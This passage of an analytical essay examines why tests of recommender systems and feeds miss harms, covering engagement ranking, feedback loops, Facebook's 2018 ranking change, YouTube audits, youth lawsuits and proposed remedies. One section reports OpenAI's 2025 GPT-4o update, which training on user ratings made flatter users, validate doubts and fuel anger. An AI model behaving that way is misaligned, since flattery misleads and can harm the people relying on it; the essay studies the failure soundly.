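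However, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. Accounts that post more often take up more of it, and people choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has already shown them. Milli and colleagues raise the second problem about their own study. If years of engagement ranking have led people to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds are angrier too, and comparing those feeds with engagement-ranked ones understates the effect of the ranking.

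### Time people would rather not spend

The most common complaint about engagement ranking is that it makes people spend too much time online. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid a randomly chosen group to cut down on social media and similar apps for three weeks. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

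Another random group could set daily time limits on their phones, without being paid to do so. They reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People already spending as much time as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits that reduced their use. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Unlike the fall in use, the exact percentage depends on their model of how people make choices.

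This is the most direct evidence on the value part of the gap between test and outcome, because a platform that measures watch time counts unwanted minutes the same as wanted ones. But Allcott and colleagues varied payments and limits, not the ranking, and people also lose track of time with novels and card games, which have no ranking. Finding out how much of the 31% comes from the ranking would require offering the same limits to people with ranked and unranked feeds and comparing how much each group uses them.

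In other trials, people stopped using a platform completely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users' reported wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations and their political polarisation fell. A much larger trial before the 2020 election compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

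These averages are small, and they include the effects of everything people give up when they leave, such as the ranking, the advertisements, comparing themselves with friends and the time spent. If quitting improves wellbeing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average, changing only the ranking would probably do less. Most of the feed experiments could not detect an effect that small. In the X trial, the interval for life satisfaction after switching the ranking on included a loss of 0.09 standard deviations, as large as the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018. So the lack of a significant effect on wellbeing does little to show whether ranking is harmless or causes most of the harm of being on the platform.

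### What the average leaves out

None of these experiments reports how the effects varied across individual users. An ordinary experiment can't observe this directly, because each person gets only one version of the feed and nobody knows how that person would have felt with the other. An average improvement of 2.11 points in feelings about opponents could mean that everyone warmed by 2.11 points, or that one person in twenty warmed by about 42 points and the rest not at all.

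Researchers can compare average effects between groups. Piccardi and colleagues did this for party and several other characteristics they had chosen in advance, and found no significant differences. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinion seemed to shift among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but they say their sample was too small for reliable comparisons. A vulnerable minority may also be scattered across all of these groups, in which case such comparisons would not reveal it.

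Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, but half spent 19 minutes or less. The extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each person's feed, with a median of 22. Most of the exposure therefore went to a minority of heavy users. Any harm from ranking may be concentrated among these users, but averages that count every participant equally give them little weight.

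Detecting rare harms also requires much larger samples. About 600 people in the X trial switched the ranking on. If the ranking badly harms one user in a thousand, a group of that size has a 55% chance of containing nobody who would be harmed. Even a more common harm requires a large experiment. If 2% of people are severely distressed anyway and the ranking raises this to 2.5%, an experiment needs nearly 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Platforms' A/B tests often include millions of people, so they can easily run experiments of this size, but they would have to ask users about distress as well as record their clicks.

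Each of these trials compares only two or three ways of arranging a feed, so even complete data on how results vary across users would not show a heavy tail across candidate algorithms.

### One feed at a time

Nearly everyone else kept their usual feed during these trials, so the trials, like small A/B tests, miss any feedback loop that involves changes in what other people write. Milli and colleagues note that neither the Facebook trial nor their own study covered such effects.

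For example, suppose that each person writes one hostile post a day, plus 0.4 more for each hostile post they read. On a neutral feed, people read as many hostile posts as the average person writes, and engagement ranking doubles that number. With engagement ranking, everyone then reads 10 hostile posts a day and writes 5, because 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5. If researchers switch one user to a neutral feed, she reads 5 instead of 10. If the platform switched everyone, people would also write less, and the number each person reads would settle at about 1.7. The experiment on one user would therefore underestimate how much the ranking raises her daily exposure, giving 5 posts instead of about 8.3.

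The error is far greater for a new version that promotes hostile posts more strongly. Suppose it multiplies them by 2.4 instead of 2. In a test on a few users, they read about 12 hostile posts a day instead of 10, which looks like a minor drawback. After the launch, each user's extra hostility adds to everyone else's, and the number climbs to 60 before settling. If the new version multiplied hostile posts by 2.5, the test would show about 12.5, but after the launch the number would keep rising, though in reality people would run out of time or leave. As in the earlier watch-time example, versions that look almost identical in small tests could have extremely different outcomes after launch.

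An experiment on individuals can still measure one step of the loop. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users, whose own posts then became less toxic, so the number that is 0.4 in the example is probably above zero on real platforms. Estimating the effect of a launch from this result requires assumptions about how posts spread and whether people react to the tenth hostile post as they did to the first.

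## What do the records of deployed systems show?

When a company releases a change to all users, no group stays on the old version for comparison. Outsiders have to rely on leaked memos, court files, audits and the occasional published post-mortem. These are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they cover effects that small experiments miss, such as publishers changing what they write.

### Facebook's points for comments

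In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site and get more from it. Facebook also had a business reason, according to internal documents cited in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

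Facebook's new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), counted a like as 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text as 5, and a significant comment as 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hostile comments earned the same points as friendly ones of the same length. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes before multipliers.

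The earliest tests that Hagey and Horwitz describe date from August 2018, months after the announcement. Time spent had fallen, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. By those figures the change was working, but Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

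Some of what Zuckerberg had promised happened. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But the formula also rewarded reshares, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Publishers and political parties told Facebook that the new ranking favored divisive and negative posts. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to the company that divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers recorded a Polish party's estimate that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the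 researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

A small test before the launch could not have detected how parties would adapt, because they had no reason to adapt to a change that reached only a few users. Suppose a new ranking shows each negative post to twice as many people as each positive one. If a party writes half its posts in each tone, 67% of what its readers see is negative, and a test would measure that figure. If the party shifts to 80% negative posts after the launch, the figure rises to 89%.

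The evidence that producers adapted is stronger than the evidence of how much they adapted. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, reported by Facebook's researchers and then by a newspaper. Parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame an algorithm, and so did Peretti, whose company had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Anger did not guarantee success, since traffic to Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, fell by 46% in the same period, compared with 12% for ABC News.

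Outside figures don't establish whether Facebook's change made content angrier or more divisive. A security firm, Constella Intelligence, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could easily have caused much of that rise. About 14 months after Facebook's change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab acknowledged that the same content might have risen even without the algorithm.

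People in several countries described their own part in the loop from ranking to producers and back to the feed, which is evidence of the loop, but nobody measured its strength. It is also unknown whether readers became more inclined to comment on hostile posts as they saw more of them, which would be a second loop.

Facebook employees proposed weakening one component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", which promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, doing so for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI, the measure that staff suspected of causing the problem.

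Replying for Facebook, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a dedicated team worked on limiting the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the memos made a narrower claim about how the change affected posts on Facebook. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

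### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people would watch for a long time over videos that they would merely click on. Covington and Adams later explained that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. Watch time was meant to be closer than clicks to what users value, and it probably was.

The best-known complaint came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. In a 2018 *New York Times* article, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, she argued that YouTube's recommender kept people watching by offering them more and more extreme versions of whatever they had started with. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube offered her white supremacist material. Her account was based on her own experience with a few accounts, but many people found the feedback loop she described plausible.

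In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. But people can also find far-right channels through friends, searches or links from other sites. When the researchers collected recommendations in 2019, they could reach far-right videos through YouTube's suggestions of channels but not through its suggestions of videos. Their method ignored personalisation, so it could not test whether personalised recommendations lead users to more extreme content.

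Later audits used automated accounts with viewing histories. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them and found that YouTube recommended videos matching each account's politics. Recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts watched more. The share from channels the researchers classed as problematic grew but never exceeded 2.5%, though more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

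An audit of this kind doesn't show what a person would have watched without the recommender. To estimate this, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Some bots replayed the viewing of real people, while others started with the same history and then followed recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer.

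This is strong evidence against the simple complaint that the recommender pulls an average viewer towards extremes. It fits a study of 1,181 Americans by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in which a small group with strong existing resentments did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Those viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

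But bots can't test the feedback loop, because a bot has no tastes to change. In the earlier example of items A and B, where each showing of B made the user a little more likely to click on it, a bot with a fixed 40% chance of clicking on B would never reveal the effect. And as in the feed experiments, the real people's histories may already reflect years of recommendations.

The other difficulty is that all the audits described here collected their data on recommendations after YouTube announced, in January 2019, that it would recommend less "borderline" content. YouTube later reported that US watch time from such recommendations had fallen by 70%. Nobody outside the company can now audit the recommender that Tufekci complained about. Her claim about 2018 could be right even if the later system has a moderating effect.

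### A chatbot that flattered its users

A company can train a chatbot on users' reactions much as it would train a recommender system, although a chatbot writes its answers instead of selecting them from a catalogue. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case where this training went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

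OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test before deployment specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because users had responded favourably.

Part of the trouble was that training and the live A/B tests both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the tests also used side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, training on these ratings makes flattery more likely, and it then shows up as an improvement in the test. Adding users to the test would not have fixed this, because it would only have made the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

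OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

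The error belongs mainly to the value part of the gap. Users rated the new model well, but OpenAI concluded within days that those ratings did not reflect what it wanted for its users. It is less clear whether a feedback loop contributed. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People might well come to expect flattery and rate it more highly, and those ratings would then shape the next model. But the update was live for less than a week, and OpenAI published no data on whether its users changed.

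Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI published no results for the individual changes and no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't check this explanation or say how large the gap was between tested and deployed performance.

### Young users and the courts

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made internal company research public. The court records include allegations, evidence and findings, which carry very different weight. A plaintiff can allege anything plausible, evidence is whatever the parties submit to the court, and only a judge or jury makes findings.

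In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts that described a 2020 Meta study code-named Project Mercury. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts alleged that Meta had buried the result, while Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. The reported effect is in the same direction as in the published deactivation trials, but like them, the study can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

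According to an internal Facebook slide from 2019, which *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such issues. The figure is also based on what girls believed caused their feelings, which is useful to know but doesn't measure Instagram's effect.

By November 2026, the main youth cases had ended as follows.

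| Case | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Jury verdict of $6 million, March 2026 | Negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to one woman |
| New Mexico, first phase | Jury penalty of $375 million, March 2026 | Meta broke consumer protection law |
| New Mexico, second phase | Judge's order of $567 million, August 2026 | Meta created a public nuisance |
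| US states against Meta | Settlement of up to $18 billion, August 2026 | None |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Settlements of about $27 million, May 2026 | None |
| Second Los Angeles test case | Settlements, the last in November 2026 | None |

The Los Angeles verdict comes closest to a finding that a platform's design harmed a user. The plaintiff, then 20, said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had led to addiction and contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and found that both had failed to warn users adequately and acted with "malice, oppression or fraud".

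Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused both companies a new trial in June, and both have since appealed the verdict. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July and argues that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. YouTube appealed within a week of Meta, according to Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them* (2026). One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it isn't a social media platform.

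The verdict is weaker evidence about ranking than the headlines suggest. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads more posts as a person scrolls. A jury can reasonably find that such features harmed someone without deciding whether a different ranking would have helped. A jury also decides what is more likely than not in one person's case, and a "substantial factor" need not be the only or largest cause.

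The same law limited what the judge in New Mexico could do. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* describes how Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. But according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm. The first phase of the New Mexico case concerned whether Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the jury reached $375 million by applying the maximum penalty of $5,000 to 75,000 violations, so the total reflects the number of violations rather than an estimate of harm. Meta has said it will appeal both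 decisions.

The states' case against Meta was settled before the jury could decide whether the allegations were true. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. Meta denied this. A former insider testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and can keep its personalised recommendations, although teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed.

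In October 2026, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, but that case was mainly about what Facebook had told people about privacy and had little to do with recommender systems. One question was more closely related to the feed: whether Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) reports that the jury found the state had not proved its case on that question.

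None of these findings establishes a feedback loop. The plaintiff in Los Angeles described an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications that kept her on her phone, which is how one would expect a habit to form. But the jury did not have to decide whether the recommender learned from her habit and strengthened it. More verdicts may follow. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending cases against the four largest platforms. The verdicts won't be a fair sample of those cases, because companies have good reason to settle the ones they expect to lose badly.

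### How a failure gets on the record

These cases show that a company can launch a change that its metrics favour and later find that users dislike it or that it does damage. Facebook and OpenAI both documented this themselves, but we can't tell from these cases how often it happens.

Suppose that platforms have launched 10,000 changes and outsiders know of five that did serious harm. There may have been ten harmful changes, of which outsiders learned of half, or a thousand, of which they learned of one in 200. Estimating the rate of serious harm from the number of known cases requires some idea of how likely a failure is to become known, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

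Journalists, lawyers and researchers look for failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, lists Facebook's 2018 change, but a ranking change that worked as intended would fall outside its scope. Companies have an incentive to publish results that reflect well on them, such as Google's finding that fewer ads could pay off in the long run. Most changes make almost no difference, and those leave no public record.

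The record also distorts the tail. Suppose that the severity of harmful launches follows a power law with tail index 3, and that the chance of a case becoming public is proportional to its severity. The density of all cases falls as x to the power −4. Multiplying by x gives the density of the public ones, which falls as x to the power −3, so their tail index is 2. Someone who treated the public cases as a random sample would conclude that the variance was infinite when it was not. (A chance can't exceed 1, so the proportionality has to stop at some severity, beyond which the true index would reappear.)

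Whether a failure appears in these records depends on how easily people can notice it as well as on how severe it is. People noticed the flattery in GPT-4o over a weekend because anyone could read an answer, see what was wrong with it and post it online. Problems with a feed are harder to notice because each user sees a different one, and hardly anyone can say what theirs would have looked like under another ranking. Facebook learned that its feed had got worse by surveying people, and the public learned of it three years later from leaked documents. A recommender that gradually changed people's habits over several years would be much less likely to appear in these records, even if it did more harm in total.

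## What can narrow the gap?

A remedy can make tests more accurate on average and still leave very large errors as common as before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's conjecture is about those errors, so a remedy that improves only the typical test does little to address the problem they describe.

### Repairing the log

Engineers can reduce estimation errors by showing some items at random. Suppose a platform fills 1% of its slots with random picks from a shortlist of 100 videos. Each video on the list then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given slot, so no inverse propensity weight can exceed 10,000. If users click on 5% of ordinary recommendations and 1% of random ones, the platform loses 0.8% of its clicks.

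Capping the weights removes the heavy tail from the estimate, though a cap of 10,000 helps only if the log contains far more than 10,000 impressions. Videos that never reach the shortlist still leave no record. Random picks from a catalogue of a million videos would cover every video, but each one's guaranteed chance of being shown would fall to 1 in 100 million. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that a recommender that chose everything at random would have no feedback loop but would be unacceptably bad.

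Clipping caps the weights without requiring any random recommendations. Engineers choose a limit λ and replace every weight above it with λ. In the earlier example where the weights had infinite variance, clipping them at 100 makes the estimated click rate only 0.5% too low on average, if the true rate is the same for everyone. With a true rate of 0.05 and a log of 10,000 impressions, the standard error is about 0.005.

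Clipping lowers estimates more for unusual recommenders. If the old system showed an item once in 1,000 impressions, clipping at 100 cuts its average estimate from the correct 0.05 to 0.005. The top score among 100 such candidates is often 0.3 or more without clipping, but usually 0.03 or less with it. Clipping prevents extreme overestimates, but it makes engineers more likely to reject a good system that differs a lot from the old one.

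In *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020) combine weighting with a model that predicts each user's response. The weights apply only to the model's errors, so they have less to correct when the model is good. They show that clipping minimises an upper bound on the error when nothing is known about the model's quality. For a good model, they derive a different rule, which turns a weight of w into λw/(w² + λ). With λ = 100, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 1,000 becomes about 0.1, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the model where the log has little relevant data. Their estimators usually did better than existing ones on benchmark problems, but none of those problems included users who change.

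Krauth, Wang and Jordan propose correcting the training data with causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). A recommender that happens to show drama films to two people who like drama may keep showing them drama and never learn that one also likes horror and the other science fiction. CAFL records how likely the system was to make each recommendation, given its estimates at the time, and gives the unlikely ones more weight in retraining. Suppose there are 100 possible user-item pairs and the system has collected ten ratings one at a time. The first rating gets a weight of 0.11 if the system had a 50% chance of making that recommendation, 9.2 if it had a 0.1% chance, and 1 if all pairs were equally likely.

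Unlike ordinary weighting, the method works when a system never recommends the same item to a user twice. The proof assumes that every pairing of user and item has some chance of appearing at some point, and that recommending an item to one user doesn't affect that user's ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, in the same round. It also assumes that a person would respond to an item the same way whenever they saw it, which rules out changes in taste. So despite its name, CAFL reduces only the estimation part of the gap. Krauth and colleagues suggest extending it to tastes that vary over time, but that alone would not capture changes that the recommendations cause.

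All the evidence on CAFL comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL had a mean squared error of 1.818, against 2.001 with no correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method. This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated system was only ten times as likely to recommend an item it ranked in a user's top 100 as any other item. CAFL also improved accuracy in two other simulations, though training on random data usually improved it more. It made users' recommendations less alike in one of these two simulations and more alike in the other. The method doesn't limit the weights, so one very unlikely recommendation can still dominate the training.

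### Keeping the loop inside the test

In the earlier watch-time example with r = 0.9, shared training data kept viewing at 1.94 hours in the test, compared with 10 hours after a full launch. If the new version learned only from its own users and retrained daily on the previous day's data, their viewing would reach 5.7 hours on the seventh day. Separate data can therefore expose the runaway versions that the conjecture is about, if people respond quickly enough.

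Brennan and colleagues simulated this design and two alternatives. One splits the items as well as the users, so each group sees only its half of the catalogue. The other assigns whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to the same version. All three reduced the bias from shared data. In the main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worked least well.

Each design has a drawback. With less data or fewer items, both versions make worse recommendations, and one may get worse by more than the other. This is especially likely if the new version learns from 5% of users and the old one from 95%. A fairer test gives the old version a separate 5% and leaves the other 90% out of the comparison. Clustering avoids this loss of data but gives less precise results. The simulated users' tastes were fixed, so the results don't show how well any of these designs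 would detect a growing habit.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes training each version's model on all the data, but with different weights. Suppose half of users have each version, and 80 of every 100 showings of long videos come from the new one. Each record of a long video then counts 1.6 times when training the new model and 0.4 times when training the old one. This gives each model the mix of videos it would have had if everyone used its version. In Si's simulations, this gave lower bias and variance than the alternatives. But the method treats a response from one group as a substitute for a response from the other, which may be misleading if the new version has changed how its users respond.

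### Watching after the launch

Companies can keep a random group of users on the old version for months after a launch. In the earlier example, a one-week test captures 20% of the change in viewing, while a 12-week comparison captures 93%. The long experiments at Google and Facebook found effects that short tests would have missed. Withholding every launch from one group for six months can also reveal changes that are harmful only in combination.

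Such a holdout group has few drawbacks if it is small, although its members go without improvements and engineers have to maintain the old version. The greater problem is that everyone else already has the new version, so although a holdout can reveal a slow harm after six months, most users will have been exposed to it for that long. A long test before launch exposes fewer people but misses how creators and other users adapt. Neither comparison captures changes that spread to both groups.

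A staged release can capture some of them. The company decides beforehand which results would make it withdraw the new version, then raises that version's share of users in steps. The table extends the earlier example of hostile posts, in which the new version multiplies exposure by 2.4 instead of 2. It shows how many hostile posts people read per day once each stage has settled.

| Share of users with the new version | Users of the old version | Users of the new version |
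|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | – |
| 5% | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 15 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 20 |
| 75% | 25 | 30 |
| 100% | – | 60 |

Users of the new version read 20% more hostile posts than users of the old version at every stage, so a withdrawal rule based on the difference between the groups would never detect the growing problem. A rule based on the level among users of the old version could detect it, because by the 25% stage that level has risen by a quarter even though their version has not changed.

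An election could cause the same rise, so the company would do better to release the change in some regions before others and compare them. It would also have to wait at each stage for people to adapt, which might take months. If a harm appears during that wait and in something the company measures, a staged release limits extreme failures by limiting how many people they reach.

Deciding on the rule beforehand matters because good engagement figures give a team a strong reason to proceed. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, OpenAI promised to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Withdrawing a system also doesn't undo all its effects. When researchers switched off X's ranking for people who had been using it, those users' political opinions did not move back.

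### Penalising changes in preference

Another approach is to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences and penalize it for unwanted changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model of users on past interactions and use it to simulate how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the results with shifts they consider safe, such as those that would have happened without the system's influence. A recommender loses reward for moving people outside this safe set. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

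In the earlier example of items A and B, a hundred showings of B are expected to get 33.5 more clicks than a hundred showings of A, and they raise the user's chance of clicking on B by 50 percentage points. If the system has to show the same item every time, it chooses A when the penalty is more than 0.67 clicks per percentage point.

Such a penalty discourages welcome changes as well as harmful ones, so someone has to decide which preferences to protect. Protecting the user's current tastes would discourage her from learning to like anything new, and those tastes may already be the result of years of recommendations. Protecting the tastes she would have developed without the system is more appealing, but nobody can observe them, and any other way of finding videos would also have influenced her. One could ask her later whether she is glad her tastes changed, but she may approve because of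 the change itself.

A penalty on average change also does little to protect a vulnerable minority, so preventing extreme cases would require a limit on change for each user. The simulation of users has errors too, and a recommender trained hard against it may exploit them, just as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

### Asking people what they value

The most direct way to reduce the value part of the gap is to ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time. Engineers can train a model to predict the answers for everyone else and add the prediction to the ranking score. In the earlier example from X, a post that the user agrees with scored 0.154 and an annoying one scored 0.28. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that she would call the first post worthwhile and a 10% chance for the second. If the prediction has a weight of 0.5, the scores become 0.454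 and 0.33, and the post she agrees with now ranks higher.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence on such methods in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, following a one-day workshop with experts from companies and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform, and that adding survey answers about individual posts, or indicators of quality, can make them more likely still. So a platform may be able to use these signals without hurting its long-term business, even if clicks fall at first.

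But retention also measures behaviour, and habit can raise it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can affect how often people say they have experienced things like harassment, but rarely affect wellbeing, satisfaction or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The evidence that these signals help platforms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people. Newer trials have not settled this, because the 2026 questionnaire test lasted only a week and the 2025 reranking experiment on X changed feelings about opponents only slightly.

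People may skip surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Even direct judgements can be a bad guide to what people value. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Asking people again a month later would probably produce better but far fewer answers.

Quality ratings depend less on a user's immediate reaction, but someone has to choose the raters and the standard. Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid this choice by favouring content that people approve of across political divides. Suppose 80% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users like one post, while 45% and 40% like another. If the two sides are equal in size, the first post gets more likes overall, 45% against 42.5%. But a ranking that uses the lower of the two sides' approval rates puts the second post ahead, 40% to 10%.

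X uses a more elaborate version of this idea in Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Meta began testing a similar system in the United States in 2025, and X announced a pilot the same year to find posts that people with opposing views like. Choosing corrections is a narrower task than ranking a whole feed, so a method that works for corrections may not work for feeds. Cunningham and colleagues find evidence, though, that approval from diverse groups is a good sign of quality.

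Bridging makes it harder for a post to succeed by enraging one side, which protects against one kind of extreme failure. It doesn't protect against content that both sides find equally habit-forming, or against hostility towards a group that both sides dislike.

### Choosing less greedily

A company can also reduce the damage from a bad measure by selecting less strictly. However, the stopping fraction derived earlier is hard to apply, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether their rule is robust.

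A simpler rule is to choose at random among the top 10% of candidates. A disaster is then at most ten times as likely as it would be if the company chose at random from all of them, however heavy the tail of the gap is and however the gap depends on the goal. If one candidate in a thousand is a disaster, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 100. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, quantilization, for AI systems in general. The company gives up the best-scoring version, though, which is often a good one. The guarantee is also useless if disasters are common among the candidates, so the method works best when the candidates are small edits to a system that people already know well.

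Engineers can also combine several measures, each with its own error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging independent measures reduces the typical error but leaves the average with as heavy a tail as the worst of them. For example, suppose one of five measures has an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and the other four have normal errors. For the average error to exceed a large x, the bad measure's error must exceed about 5x, which has a probability of 1/(125x³). Large errors are 125 times rarer than with the bad measure alone, but a tenfold larger error is still only a thousand times less likely, so the tail index is still 3. (The paper's formula for the typical error of an average divides by √n where it should divide by n. As printed, it implies that averaging equally noisy measures achieves nothing.)

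The median of the five, by contrast, can't exceed x unless at least three measures do, and at least two of those must be sound ones with normal errors. The bad measure therefore can't produce a heavy tail in the median by itself, however wrong it is.

The median helps even if all five measures have this heavy tail, as long as their errors are independent. Each error exceeds 10 with probability 1 in 1,000. The average of the five errors exceeds 10 about once in 17,000 cases. The median exceeds 10 about once in 100 million cases, because at least three of the five errors must exceed 10 at once. The median's tail index is 9.

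Measures of a recommender are rarely independent, though. Suppose a habit-forming version has a true value of −10. It scores 8, 9 and 7 on clicks, watch time and likes, but −8 in a survey and −9 from expert raters. The average is 1.4 and the median is 7, so the median is further from the truth. The three engagement measures are nearly the same measure counted three times, but they outnumber the other two and so determine the median.

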